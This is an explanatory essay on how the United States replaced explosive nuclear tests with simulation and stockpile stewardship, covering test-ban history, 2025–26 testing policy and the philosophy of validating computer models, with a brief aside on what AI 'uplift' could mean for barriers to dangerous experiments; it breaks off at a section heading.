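# Simulation as a Substitute for Weapons Testing, and What It Implies for AI

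## What did weapons tests do that simulation had to replace?

A nuclear weapons test is a deliberate nuclear explosion, set off to learn how a device behaves or to prove that it works. From 1945 until the mid-1990s, the main nuclear powers relied on tests whenever they built a new weapon. They then stopped testing, at least openly, but kept their arsenals. Their laboratories needed other evidence that the weapons would work, so they turned to computer simulation, laboratory experiments and the records of old tests. This history now interests people who study artificial intelligence, because AI systems may partly replace experiments in other dangerous fields.

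### The testing era and its end

A full test tries the complete system under real conditions. For a nuclear weapon, that means an explosion with nuclear yield, the energy that nuclear reactions release. States have carried out more than 2,000 such tests, over half of them American, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) gives the official US count as 1,054 between 1945 and 1992. In *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship* (2016), Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl recall about one explosion a week at the Nevada site at the height of the Cold War. France carried out 210 tests between 1960 and 1996, 17 in the Algerian Sahara and 193 in French Polynesia, according to *Les grands enjeux pour la France de l'arrêt des essais nucléaires* by the CEA, the French atomic energy commission, which builds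 the country's warheads.

Nuclear testing ended in stages. The Soviet Union announced a moratorium in October 1991. On 8 April 1992 the French prime minister, Pierre Bérégovoy, told parliament that France would suspend its Pacific tests. Later that year the US Congress imposed a nine-month pause, which President Clinton extended in July 1993. France resumed testing in 1995 for one last campaign, and in January 1996 President Chirac announced a permanent end to French testing.

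The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) was meant to make the pause permanent. Negotiators in Geneva needed consensus but finished in August 1996 without it, so the text went to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by vote on 10 September. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), from the international physicians' movement against nuclear weapons, calls this an unusual ending. Article I, as printed in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The United States, Britain and France read this as a zero-yield rule, which allows subcritical experiments that use nuclear material but cannot produce a self-sustaining chain reaction.

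The CTBT is still not in force after thirty years. CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation* (2026) counts 188 signatures and 179 ratifications, but the treaty requires ratification by 44 named states and lacks nine of them. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed but have not ratified (the US Senate rejected the treaty 51 to 48 in 1999). India, North Korea and Pakistan never signed, and all three have tested since 1996. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

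The wider moratorium is also under strain. The United States has accused Russia and China of conducting very small tests. Both deny it, and nobody has independently confirmed the accusations. In late 2025 the United States and Russia each threatened to resume testing (Lederer, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026). In October 2026 the Arms Control Association wrote that there was still no state openly violating the ban.

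### The jobs of a full test

Fetter (1992), in *Reasons for Nuclear Testing*, concluded that the main purpose of testing, at least in the United States and the Soviet Union, was to develop new weapons. The National Academy of Sciences reached the same conclusion in *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002), and added that only a small fraction of the designs tested were identical to designs that entered the stockpile. Tests to check whether a finished weapon still worked were rare.

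In development work, a test could prove the experts wrong. In *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing*, Miller (2025), a former director of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (one of the two US laboratories that design nuclear weapons), describes joining a design group in 1974. The group's project used ideas that the design tools of the day could not handle, and the design did not perform as expected. The group started again, and about four months later it had built and successfully tested a replacement.

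Test explosions revealed much less about weapons already in service. Fetter found only one case in which a nuclear test had uncovered a problem in a stockpiled weapon. Inspectors found most faults by taking weapons apart. Brookings' *Non-explosive nuclear testing* reports that since 1958 US inspectors had dismantled and examined more than 13,800 weapons of 45 types, which led to some 800 findings, about half of which required action. Once inspectors suspected a fault in the nuclear components, a full test could confirm it or check the repair. NTI (2023) lists both among the purposes of US testing.

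The weapons laboratories concluded from those repairs that nobody could keep the stockpile reliable without tests, since tests had helped to correct a series of faults. Fetter thought this was a poor inference, because some of the tests had shown that the suspected problem did not exist, and in many other cases a fix without testing was available but less convenient. He seems right, but his count of a single case slightly favors his side because it leaves out faults that were found by testing during development and so never reached the stockpile.

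Tests also supported certification, the formal judgement by responsible experts that a weapon is safe and will work. Sources disagree about how much. The French CEA's *Les 20 ans du programme Simulation* (2016) treats the tests as the guarantee of each successive generation of warheads. Miller argues that "nuclear weapons were never certified by nuclear tests", because there were too few tests, over too narrow a range of conditions, and the tested device usually differed from the one in service. Experts weighed the test results along with calculations, non-nuclear experiments and safety margins to reach their judgement.

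Miller is not a neutral source, since he helped to create the programme that replaced testing and wrote his paper to rebut a call for new tests. But rough arithmetic supports his claim. Reis and colleagues count more than 70 types of US warhead, so if the United States had divided its 1,054 tests equally among 70 types, each would have had about 15. If all 15 succeeded, a statistician could say with 95 per cent confidence only that the weapon works at least 82 per cent of the time (0.82^15 is about 0.05, so a less reliable weapon would have less than a one-in-twenty chance of passing every test). No military would accept that figure, and the actual statistical evidence was weaker still, because most tests were of something other than the finished weapon. Simulation therefore had to replace one strong source of evidence for expert judgement, rather than a statistical proof of reliability.

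Weapons scientists developed their expertise through testing. Reis, who ran the US weapons programme at the Department of Energy from 1993 to 1999, and colleagues call the tests "final exams" for the scientists as well as the warheads. According to the CEA, designers learned by predicting what the instruments would record and comparing their predictions with the results, and nobody vouched for a French weapon until they had several successful tests behind them. A 1987 Livermore conference paper, *Nuclear weapon R and D and the role of nuclear testing*, lists maintaining scientific judgement among four fundamental reasons to test.

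Weapons tests could prove scientists' theories wrong. Fetter suspected that without them, scientists might grow more sure of those theories, although the usual worry is that designers will lose confidence. More than thirty years later Miller, who in 1992 had told Congress that the country was not ready for tighter limits on testing, names overconfidence as the major risk facing the laboratories.

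Finally, tests demonstrated a country's capability to others. Fetter argued that every nuclear power except the United States staged its first test as much to announce its capability as to check the design. He also distinguished reliability, which is how often a weapon would work, from confidence, which is what people believe about its reliability. Deterrence depends on confidence, including the adversary's, and either can fall without the other. Explosions that seismometers could detect on other continents did a good deal to support confidence. Rivals cannot observe a calculation in a secure computing centre, and Reis and colleagues write that the planners of the US replacement programme wanted its new research facilities partly to display continuing competence.

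### What a simulation code does

The remaining job of a test was to supply measurements for computer models. A simulation code is a program that calculates how a physical system behaves from equations and measured data. It typically divides the object into many small cells, solves an approximate version of the equations in each one, and moves forward through time in small steps. Smaller cells bring the answer closer to the exact solution of the equations but require more computing. If an equation leaves something out, or the figure for a material's strength is wrong, using smaller cells doesn't correct the error.

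An engineer has a code that calculates how far a footbridge's deck sags under a load, but she does not know exactly how stiff the finished bridge is. She puts a 10-tonne load on it, measures a sag of 20 millimetres, and adjusts the stiffness in the code until the code also gives 20 millimetres. Adjusting a model until its results match measurements already made is called calibration. The match proves very little about the code, because she could have matched almost any single measurement by adjusting the stiffness.

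So she uses the code to predict how far the deck will sag under 15 tonnes, then tries that load. The code predicts 30 millimetres, and the real deck sags 31. Checking a model's predictions against reality for its intended use is called validation, and if the bridge will only ever carry loads of that size, she can reasonably stop there. Now someone wants to drive a 60-tonne crane across. The code still produces an answer, 120 millimetres, but at 60 tonnes the steel may bend permanently or a joint may give way, and neither of her trials could have revealed that. Using a model for conditions outside those in which anyone has checked it is called extrapolation.

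*The US Is Building a New Truck for Nukes* (Lee, 2026) describes how Sandia National Laboratories used rockets to drive a prototype transporter, loaded with mock warheads, into a barrier. Sandia will use the data from this one expensive test to build a simulation of many other kinds of crash. The simulated results deserve less trust for crashes that differ more from the test.

Both sides of the argument over nuclear testing use such comparisons. Mark Schneider, the analyst Miller set out to rebut, likens a stockpile without tests to new aircraft that enter service without a test flight. Miller replies that almost all modern aircraft fly as designed the first time. That is a fair point about how good the predictions have become, though manufacturers still fly extensive tests. Schneider accepts that nobody loads a full-size bridge until it breaks; engineers break scale models and build in a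 generous margin of strength. A wide margin is also central to Miller's own case, because it allows a prediction to be somewhat wrong without the weapon failing.

### How codes and tests grew up together

Simulation was part of weapons testing for decades before it replaced the tests in the 1990s. France's first test, in 1960, drew on complex calculations by early computers. According to the CEA, testing and simulation became more closely linked over the following decades. At first, the instruments mainly recorded a device's power. Later ones could track what happened inside it. Physicists used these measurements to improve their models, and they wrote more elaborate codes to predict what the instruments would record at the next test.

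American practice was less tidy. Livermore staff have recalled adjusting numerical "knobs" in their codes until the results matched an underground test. Miller confirms that in the testing years designers had to calibrate heavily to individual tests before they could extrapolate at all, and often needed different settings for different tests within the same family of designs. If a setting has to change between similar tests, it is probably compensating for an error elsewhere in the model. One error was remarkably large. From the 1960s on, Livermore's calculations of past tests seemed to violate conservation of energy, and this was still unexplained when testing ended. Designers could tolerate the problem as long as another test was coming, but in Miller's account it became important once they had no new test data to check their codes against.

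Tuned codes were still useful. As the codes and instruments improved, new concepts that stayed close to tested designs needed fewer tests. When testing ended, designers could no longer correct the codes against new tests or take new measurements of a whole weapon at work. Laboratory experiments can validate a model piece by piece, but the CEA says the old test results are the only experimental data on the whole chain at once, and calls them irreplaceable. By its modest standard, a model is valid if it represents reality well enough, within a stated domain of use, to replace the experiment in the studies at hand.

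### From tests to barriers

States learned from weapons tests, but the need to test also held back states developing weapons, which helped anyone trying to restrain them. Tests were expensive, and the US testing budget for 1985 was $548 million, or about $1.65 billion in today's money by Miller's estimate. They were also hard to hide, and the CTBTO now has 307 certified monitoring facilities to detect them. A state that can do without a test avoids the expense and much of the risk of detection.

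Fetter argued in 1992 that computers and non-nuclear experiments had already made a test unnecessary for a basic first weapon. For many countries, he thought, the only remaining obstacle was a lack of weapons-grade material, which was scarce and closely guarded.

The same distinction matters for AI. Researchers use the word "uplift" for how much more a person can do with AI than without it. A dull answer that saves a year of failed attempts may therefore provide more uplift than an impressive one that the person could have found in a library. Trials have begun to measure uplift directly. An AI system that predicts how an experiment will turn out might provide uplift by sparing its user the experiment, along with the cost, the delay and the chance of being noticed. It would not by itself supply materials, equipment or practical skill. If AI makes experiments less necessary, which barriers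 to dangerous work fall, and which remain?

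## How did the United States replace nuclear testing?

The United States replaced nuclear testing with stockpile stewardship, a research programme to keep its nuclear weapons in service without full tests. The programme cost about as much as testing had. Simulation was the most ambitious part, but the planners never meant to rely on it alone. They committed the country to the programme before the necessary computers and laboratories existed.

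### The decision of 1993

Soon after taking office in January 1993, President Clinton ordered a review of how many more nuclear tests the country should carry out and whether it should support a treaty banning them. On 3 July he announced that the pause in testing would continue and that the government would "explore other means of maintaining our confidence" in its weapons. Two presidential directives followed. According to the Congressional Research Service, the first reportedly told the Department of Energy, which owns the weapons laboratories, to protect its ability to resume testing. The second set the policy for maintaining the stockpile without testing.

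Victor Reis chaired a planning team of six, with two members each from Livermore, Los Alamos, and Sandia. Livermore and Los Alamos are rivals in weapons design, and Sandia does the engineering. George Miller was one of the Livermore members.

The team assumed that the stockpile would shrink from about 11,000 weapons to between 1,500 and 5,000 over twenty years, and the types would stay much the same. That assumption removed the main reason for Cold War testing, which was to develop new designs. The laboratories would still have to find, understand and correct faults in ageing weapons, and tell the president if only a test could settle a question. Reis and colleagues call this a change from "build and test" to a strategy that relied on detailed scientific understanding of the warheads.

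The team put the cost at $4 billion to $5 billion a year for ten years, roughly what the testing programme had cost, so ending the tests would not save money. (That earlier figure presumably includes all the research around the tests, since the testing budget itself was far smaller.) Each of the rival laboratories would get one large new facility and its own supercomputer, an even split that probably helped win their support.

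On 11 August 1995 Clinton announced that the United States would support a treaty with a "zero yield" rule, which would ban even the very small explosions that the laboratories could otherwise have fallen back on. The White House said that the laboratory directors had given assurances that stewardship could replace testing. But Ernest Moniz, a physicist who worked on the programme early on as an under secretary and later became energy secretary, recalled at an anniversary conference that the directors "got a little bit wobbly" for a while, according to Physics Today's *Program to characterize US nuclear stockpile declared a success* (2015).

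When Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate, he said he would be prepared to withdraw from it and test if the secretaries of defence and energy could no longer certify a type of weapon they considered critical. He also promised to keep the laboratories modern and to maintain a basic ability to resume testing.

### What took the place of the tests

Moniz called the concept "elegantly simple". Scientists would divide a nuclear explosion into processes, measure each process in the laboratory and use the measurements to validate a model of that process. They would then combine the models into a simulation of the whole explosion and compare its results with records of past tests.

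The simulation codes therefore connect the rest of the evidence. The Department of Energy's *25 Years of Accomplishments*, an official history of the computing programme, describes simulation results as a cornerstone of the yearly reports on each weapon. Engineers also use the codes for ordinary engineering questions. When they were refurbishing the B61 bomb, the F-35 aircraft that would carry it was still in development, so they used Sandia's codes to work out how the two would fit together. Later flight tests confirmed the simulations. Engineers could run those tests because dropping an unarmed bomb from an aircraft is not banned, but they can check a simulated nuclear explosion only against tests that took place before 1993.

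The laboratories have reanalyzed the records of those tests with newer codes, and they use models to fill gaps in what the old instruments recorded. This gets more out of a fixed set of evidence, but a number that came from a model cannot later count as independent evidence that the model is right.

New facilities provide measurements that the old tests never gave. At Los Alamos, the Dual-Axis Radiographic Hydrodynamic Test facility takes X-ray pictures of explosive experiments on mock-ups. Livermore's National Ignition Facility uses lasers to create temperatures and pressures like those of a nuclear explosion in a very small space. Codes from the 1990s had suggested that it could reach fusion ignition, but it had still not done so in 2016. Much of the laser work can be published, so university scientists can criticise the people who look after the stockpile. Sandia's new complex designs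 and makes electronics that can survive radiation, and by 2016 it had produced some 3,000 custom chips for the navy's warheads.

Subcritical experiments use real plutonium, so they show how the material behaves in a way that a mock-up cannot. They also give staff at the Nevada site practice in many of the skills that a full test would require. The United States carried out 34 between the 1992 moratorium and May 2024, about one a year, and officials hope to reach three a year by the end of the decade. The new experiments may add precision, but they give scientists far fewer chances to be surprised than the weekly explosions of the Cold War did.

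Inspectors still take weapons apart, as they did in the testing years. Inspection matters more now because many of the weapons are over 40 years old and well past their planned lifetimes. Scientists use the findings to determine which changes the codes need to represent. When a part has aged too far, the laboratories replace it in what officials call a life extension programme. Reis and colleagues expected these refurbishments to add 20 to 30 years of service.

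The directors of the three laboratories and the commander of US nuclear forces use all this to assess the stockpile every year, as required by a law passed for the 2003 budget year. Los Alamos and Livermore check each other's work. The secretaries of energy and defence pass the assessments to the president and Congress. Any need for testing should first come to light in these assessments, because the directors can say that they have lost confidence in a weapon. In the programme's first two decades, the two secretaries certified the stockpile after every assessment.

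I would not put too much weight on the objection that the laboratories are judging their own work and that a bad report would embarrass the programme that pays them. Before 1992 the same laboratories argued that they could not manage without tests, and they would probably not have lost their funding by finding that they needed one.

The budget suggests that more of the package is physical than simulated. Williams (2026) heads the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that runs the weapons programme. In *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams*, he requests $4.6 billion for stockpile research and engineering in the 2027 budget year. Of this, $910 million would go to simulation and computing, $1.5 billion to the experiments and expertise behind the assessments, and $914 million to fusion research. The two experimental lines together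 total more than two and a half times the computing budget.

### The computing programme

In 1993 the planners estimated that they needed computers 10,000 times faster than the fastest then available, and a million times faster than those that weapons designers routinely used. They thought they had ten years to get them, because materials in the warheads were ageing and the few remaining experts with experience of underground tests would soon retire. Those experts had watched predictions succeed and fail, and the laboratories wanted them to judge the new codes before they left.

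The laboratories wanted computing speed to increase by a factor of 10,000 in ten years, well beyond what the computer industry would have delivered by itself. Under the version of Moore's law the planners used, computing speed doubles every 18 months. At that rate, it doubles 6.7 times in ten years, an increase of about 100 times (2^6.7). The laboratories had to find the remaining factor of 100 elsewhere.

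The weapons laboratories got the computing power they needed from massively parallel computers, which split a calculation among thousands of processors that work at the same time. The technology was only just becoming available, and the Department of Energy set up the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative in the mid-1990s to develop it with manufacturers. The laboratories took turns buying the next, larger machine. Charles McMillan, a later director of Los Alamos, recalled that the staff had great expertise on the older Cray computers but "did not know how to do what we needed to do" on the new ones. They had to rewrite the software and move from two-dimensional calculations to three-dimensional ones that included all the physics.

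The initiative's goal was 100 teraflops, or 100 trillion calculations a second. The table's data come from the Department of Energy history, except for Sequoia's speed, which is from Reis and colleagues, and the El Capitan entry, which is from Williams.

| Machine | Year | Trillion calculations a second | Multiple of the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI Red | 1996 | 1 | 0.01 |
| ASCI Purple | 2005 | 100 | 1 |
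| Blue Gene/L | 2007 | 500 | 5 |
| Roadrunner | 2008 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Sequoia | 2012 | 17,000 | 170 |
| El Capitan | 2025 | 1,800,000 | 18,000 |

The programme met its goal in 2005, ten years after the initiative began but two years later than the planners had allowed for in 1993. El Capitan, at Livermore, again ranked as the world's fastest computer in 2025. *Trump Order to 'Start' Nuclear Testing Raises Questions for DOE* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that Los Alamos has a companion machine called Crossroads, and that in late 2025 the department announced plans for another supercomputer to support the weapons work.

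Much of this technology spread beyond the laboratories. Massively parallel processing became the standard design for fast computers, and the programme paid for early work on the networking and file systems that many civilian computing centres now use. This spread helped science, but it also made it harder to keep such computers away from other countries' weapons programmes.

An official history naturally emphasises computer speed, because it is the easiest part of the programme to measure. A faster machine lets scientists use smaller cells, work in three dimensions and repeat a calculation many times with slightly different inputs. The repetition is especially useful because it shows how much the answer depends on quantities that nobody knows exactly. But speed cannot correct a wrong equation, so the planners also paid for experiments.

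The extent of artificial intelligence's use in this work is less clear. The department's history, which runs to 2020, already has a chapter on machine learning and AI. In April 2026 Williams told Congress that NNSA would use its computing power in the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy effort to combine AI with supercomputing across government, industry and universities. He said the agency's investments should eventually speed up the discovery and manufacture of new materials and weapons designs. He also said that spending on AI tools for the agency's information systems was growing.

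These are mostly plans. Williams did not name any warhead whose annual assessment had relied on an AI model, and when he spoke of certifying weapons, he credited physics simulations and experiments. AI may well be doing more in classified work, but the public record shows only that the agency is investing in AI and expects it to make design and production faster.

### Would the plutonium last?

Research on plutonium ageing is the best public example of stewardship settling a question that worried people. Every US warhead contains a plutonium core, called a pit. When the programme began, plutonium metal had existed for barely fifty years, and scientists knew little about how it changed with age. The country had also closed its only pit factory, at Rocky Flats in Colorado. If the old pits were deteriorating, the country would have to build an industry to replace them.

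Plutonium's radioactive decay produces helium, which collects in tiny bubbles inside the metal. Many experts expected the bubbles to merge into larger voids and weaken the metal fairly quickly. To study the problem, Los Alamos and Livermore modelled radiation damage at the scale of atoms and then at the scale of the grains that make up the metal. They also examined plutonium from old weapons, along with samples they had altered to age faster.

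The voids did not appear. More bubbles formed as the metal aged, but each seemed to reach a stable size, and the metal's other properties changed smoothly. In October 2006 the two laboratories reported that most pits in most weapon types should last at least 85 years.

Models alone could not have produced this result, because the theory beforehand suggested there would be trouble. Scientists had to examine the metal. The figure of 85 years involves some extrapolation, because no plutonium was that old in 2006 and scientists had to use artificially aged samples to represent older metal. More importantly, Reis and colleagues note that ten years later scientists still lacked complete data on how aged plutonium behaves under the violent conditions inside a detonating weapon. The research had made one frightening possibility much less likely, but scientists had not checked it directly under the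 conditions that matter most.

The reprieve did not end the demand for new pits. NNSA wants $4.9 billion for pit production in 2027 and plans for Los Alamos to make at least 100 pits by the end of 2028. Williams justifies this by citing present and future military requirements, which include both new and old warheads.

### Was the substitute good enough?

When the Senate debated the test-ban treaty in October 1999, former national security adviser Brent Scowcroft, former secretary of state Henry Kissinger and former CIA director John Deutch wrote to its Foreign Relations Committee. They said "the scientific case simply has not been made" that the country could maintain its stockpile over the long term without testing. They also thought the stewardship programme was too immature for anyone to judge whether it could replace tests.

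They were right on the second point. In 1999 the fastest computers were still short of the programme's goal, and its large facilities were unfinished. Reis and colleagues, who had reason to defend the programme, concede that the doubts were arguably justified at the time.

Sixteen years later, at the October 2015 conference marking the programme's twentieth anniversary, the people in charge declared success. Moniz said that nothing about the programme had been "guaranteed to succeed". Frank Klotz, then head of NNSA, said that scientists could now simulate every aspect of a nuclear weapon, and that they knew more about how the weapons worked and aged than they could have learned from explosive tests.

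Klotz was speaking at an anniversary celebration, where criticism was unlikely. But his claim is plausible for the separate processes, which laboratory instruments can measure far more finely than anyone could during an underground explosion. An outside panel, set up by Congress to examine how the weapons enterprise was run, had told senators in March 2014 that stewardship had succeeded in sustaining confidence in the deterrent.

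The phrase "sustaining confidence" is accurate but limited. The unbroken run of annual certifications is substantial evidence that well-informed people, with access to secret data and some duty to report bad news, have not found a problem that required a test, but it is not a record of weapons working. The long-term doubt in the 1999 letter can shrink only slowly, as the weapons age and scientists keep finding that they understand the changes. Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, the deputy energy secretary, raised another difficulty at the same conference when she said that a smaller stockpile requires greater confidence in each remaining weapon.

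The next serious challenge concerned new weapons. In 2024 Robert O'Brien, national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that Washington must test new nuclear weapons "in the real world" and "not just by using computer models". *No Need to Test, Says NNSA Nominee* (Liang, 2025) cites his article alongside a proposal from the Heritage Foundation, a think tank aligned with Trump, to cut the time needed to prepare a test to six months. Some of those who wanted tests had a different purpose. In 2020 officials had discussed using a test to pressure Russia and China in arms control talks, and the reliability of American warheads hardly matters for that purpose.

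Marvin Adams, who ran NNSA's weapons work under President Biden, responded to the technical argument in December 2024. He said he was confident, "based on purely technical considerations", that subcritical experiments and the rest of the programme could supply the information the country needed. Trump's nominees agreed. Brandon Williams told senators in April 2025 that he "would not advise testing" above the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself, though he said the decision was above his pay grade. Scott Pappano, nominated as his deputy, said he would not advocate tests because the country already had so much data.

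These answers are strong for the existing weapons but weaker against O'Brien's argument, because the 1993 team planned for a stockpile of familiar types, and a new design may differ from anything in the test record. How serious that is depends on how much the design differs, which outsiders usually cannot know.

### The order of October 2025

On 29 October 2025, shortly before he met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, President Trump announced on social media that he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, and that the process would "begin immediately". He did not say what kind of test he meant. In an interview two days later he gave a reason unrelated to other countries, saying that without tests "you don't really know how they're gonna work".

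Trump's officials explained the order differently. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, defended a resumption of testing as responsible, according to Losey (2025), in *Experts*. Two days later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said that the tests under discussion were "not nuclear explosions" but trials of the other parts of a weapon. Moniz noted that Trump had given the job to the Pentagon, which tests missiles, rather than the Department of Energy, which is responsible for testing warheads. He took this as a hint that Trump might have meant missiles, and Russia had just announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a torpedo.

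Admiral Richard Correll, the nominee to command US nuclear forces, had his Senate confirmation hearing the day after the announcement. He said he was confident in the arsenal and "wouldn't presume that the president's words meant nuclear testing", Breaking Defense (2025) reported. Some Republican senators defended the order, including Tim Sheehy, who called it "extremely reasonable", according to the Exchange Monitor.

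By February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, had said that Trump's order referred to Russian and Chinese tests that produced a nuclear yield. An analysis from the Hoover Institution contrasts this with Wright's assurance and concludes that the size of any American test remained unclear. If "equal basis" means matching the very small explosions that the United States accuses Russia and China of conducting, such tests would end the zero-yield policy of 1995 without bringing back tests like those of the Cold War.

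Jill Hruby, who headed NNSA under Biden and had earlier directed Sandia, thinks such explosions would provide additional information but that stewardship does not need them, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026). That seems a fair answer to the claim that the stockpile requires tests, but it does not refute the parity argument that rivals may be learning something while the United States abstains.

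The best reply to that argument is that Russia and China would gain more from testing than the United States would. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, argued in November 2025 that a return to testing would help them catch up, because the United States has carried out far more tests than China and has much better computational tools than either country. President Putin had already said that Russia would respond in kind if others tested.

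Practical obstacles would also slow a return to testing. The official goal is to be able to test within 24 to 36 months of a presidential decision, and the current standard requires only the explosion of an existing weapon with limited instruments. Such a test would be better suited to making a political point than to answering a hard scientific question. A 2012 study by the National Academies found that complying with safety and environmental rules would take up more of the time than the technical work. The president could waive those rules by declaring a national emergency, so the timetable depends partly on political will.

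### Where policy stands in late 2026

The United States has not resumed explosive testing, and the administration has neither withdrawn the order nor said exactly what it requires. In January 2026 Williams, by then head of NNSA, said it was "certainly not my job to agree" with the president on whether to test (Salem 2026, *NNSA's Williams*). In March DiNanno told senators that officials were "still assessing" and had not decided what a testing programme would look like, according to Defense Daily. He did not rule out full underground tests. Two days later Correll, now in command, endorsed the latest annual finding that the arsenal was safe and reliable and that there was no need to test warheads, the Navy Times reported.

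The 1992 act banned American underground tests after September 1996 unless another country tested. Three countries have tested since then, so the ban has lapsed by its own terms, and successive presidents have maintained the moratorium by policy rather than by law. The Trump administration has said that it will not ask the Senate to ratify the test-ban treaty, according to the Arms Control Association (2025).

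Members of Congress have considered both restricting explosive tests and preparing for them. In June 2026, Horsford proposed in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* to forbid explosive tests unless a foreign state tested after the law took effect or there was a technical need, with at least 180 days' notice to Congress. Some Republican offices in the Senate had considered asking for better preparations for very small explosions. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Congress Committees Seek New Nuclear Systems*, reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee took up no amendments on testing when it approved its draft of the annual defence bill.

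Diplomacy has made a little progress. In October 2026 the administration was pressing China to agree to reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026). A week before that report, NNSA set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests abroad (NNSA, 2026). On 9 October the Arms Control Association still described an American return to testing as a threat.

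The programme's purpose has changed more than its official position on testing. In April 2026 Williams told Congress that NNSA "will no longer be defined solely as a scientific stewardship organization" and would concentrate on producing weapons. A new team is meant to demonstrate novel systems within two years and have them ready for the military within another two. The Senate committee has proposed two new shorter-range weapons for which the departments had not requested money. The planners of 1993 assumed that the laboratories would look after fewer weapons, of types they already knew. Their successors are using the same codes and the same finite set of test records to support a growing list of untested weapons.

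## When can a simulation be trusted without a full test?

A simulation can be trusted more without a full test when the new case closely resembles tested ones and when the prediction could be quite wrong without the system failing. Past agreement between the simulation and tests helps less than one might expect in judging either condition.

### Why agreement with old data is not enough

The footbridge engineer's code was out by 1 millimetre at 15 tonnes. She can remove that error by letting the deck soften as the load grows, but more than one formula does this. In the table, L is the load in tonnes, and each formula gives the sag in millimetres.

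| Model | 10 tonnes | 15 tonnes | 60 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2L (her original code) | 20 | 30 | 120 |
| 1.867L + 0.0133L² | 20 | 31 | 160 |
| 1.947L + 0.000533L³ | 20 | 31 | 232 |
| Measured | 20 | 31 | never tried |

Both corrected models match her measurements exactly, yet their predictions for the crane differ by 72 millimetres. Another trial at 12 tonnes would not help her choose between them, because their predictions at that load differ by less than 0.05 millimetres. She would have to test a much heavier load to tell them apart, which is the trial she hoped to avoid.

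In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued that this problem affects every model of a natural system. They were writing about models of groundwater and buried waste, which officials were using to judge whether sites such as Yucca Mountain in Nevada would be safe. These models need figures that nobody has measured completely, such as how easily water passes through each block of rock, so modellers fill the gaps with assumptions. They may not be able to tell what is wrong when a prediction fails, and even when it succeeds, different assumptions might have worked as well.

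It is therefore a logical mistake to conclude from a match that the model is true. Oreskes and colleagues give the example of an author who says she will stay at home and revise her paper if it rains. A visitor who finds her at home revising it cannot conclude that it is raining, because she may have stayed in for another reason.

Errors can also cancel. Suppose 15 of the bridge's 20 millimetres of sag come from the beams bending and 5 from the supports settling. The engineer's code treats the supports as rigid, and when she calibrated it she compensated by making the beams too flexible, so the total came out right. Then the owner fits beams that are twice as stiff. The bending falls to 7.5 millimetres and the real deck sags 12.5, but the code attributes all 20 to bending, so it halves the total and gives 10. She could not have found the error from her earlier measurements. The same could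 happen when engineers replace one ageing part of an old weapon, if the code had been right about the whole weapon only because its errors cancelled.

A common safeguard is to calibrate a model on part of the data and check it against the rest. Oreskes and colleagues thought this check less independent than it sounds, because the model usually fits the remaining data poorly. The modellers then adjust it again, and those data become part of the calibration. Weapons scientists have a similar difficulty because they already know the results of the old tests.

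Forecasts that can be checked against later events are better evidence. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that compared the predictions of groundwater models with what had happened years later. None of the models had predicted accurately. In several cases, the modellers had calibrated them on short records that missed much of the natural range of conditions. In others, they had misunderstood the system or had not foreseen changes in conditions.

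The failure rate among five groundwater models is weak evidence about weapons codes, because the sample is small and groundwater modellers can observe very little of what they model. The strict logical argument is also of little use by itself, because it applies to every scientific theory, including those used to design safe bridges. Oreskes and colleagues accept that confirmation is a matter of degree, and that a model becomes more credible as it agrees with more observations and more kinds of observation. By that standard, a thousand nuclear tests provide a great deal of evidence for judging weapons codes, though less for conditions that none of the tests covered.

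### How a simulation earns trust

Scientists rely on simulations, often successfully, and the philosopher Eric Winsberg asks what justifies this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013, revised February 2026) sets out his view that conclusions drawn from simulation are "downward, motley and autonomous". They are downward because scientists start with accepted theory and work down to a particular case. They are motley because they depend on more than theory, including approximations, coding tricks and the hardware. They are autonomous because scientists usually turn to simulation when observations are scarce, so they cannot justify the conclusions entirely by comparison with observations. All three terms describe weapons codes well, and "autonomous" has described them better since testing ended.

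Engineers usually treat validation as separate from verification, which means checking that the computer has solved the equations accurately enough. Winsberg doubts that anyone can keep the two apart, because modellers sometimes choose equations partly to offset errors in the numerical method. If so, a code can pass as a whole even if neither the equations nor the numerical method is right on its own. He thinks modelling techniques gain credibility through long use, much as laboratory instruments do.

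Two other philosophers, Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, reply that pencil-and-paper models have all the same features. They may be right, but whether the problem is new hardly matters to someone deciding whether to rely on a code. John Symons and Ramón Alvarado raise a more serious objection. People may have good reason to trust the experts who built a simulation and the mathematics they used, but that trust does not automatically extend to the simulation itself, just as the soundness of arithmetic does not guarantee that a person will do sums correctly.

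Wendy Parker's suggestion is the most practical. She borrows the idea of a severe test from the philosophy of experiment, and asks whether the simulation would probably have given a different result if the hypothesis were false. By this standard, the engineer's trial at 15 tonnes tested her code only mildly and did not test what the bridge will do under the crane.

### Margins and uncertainties

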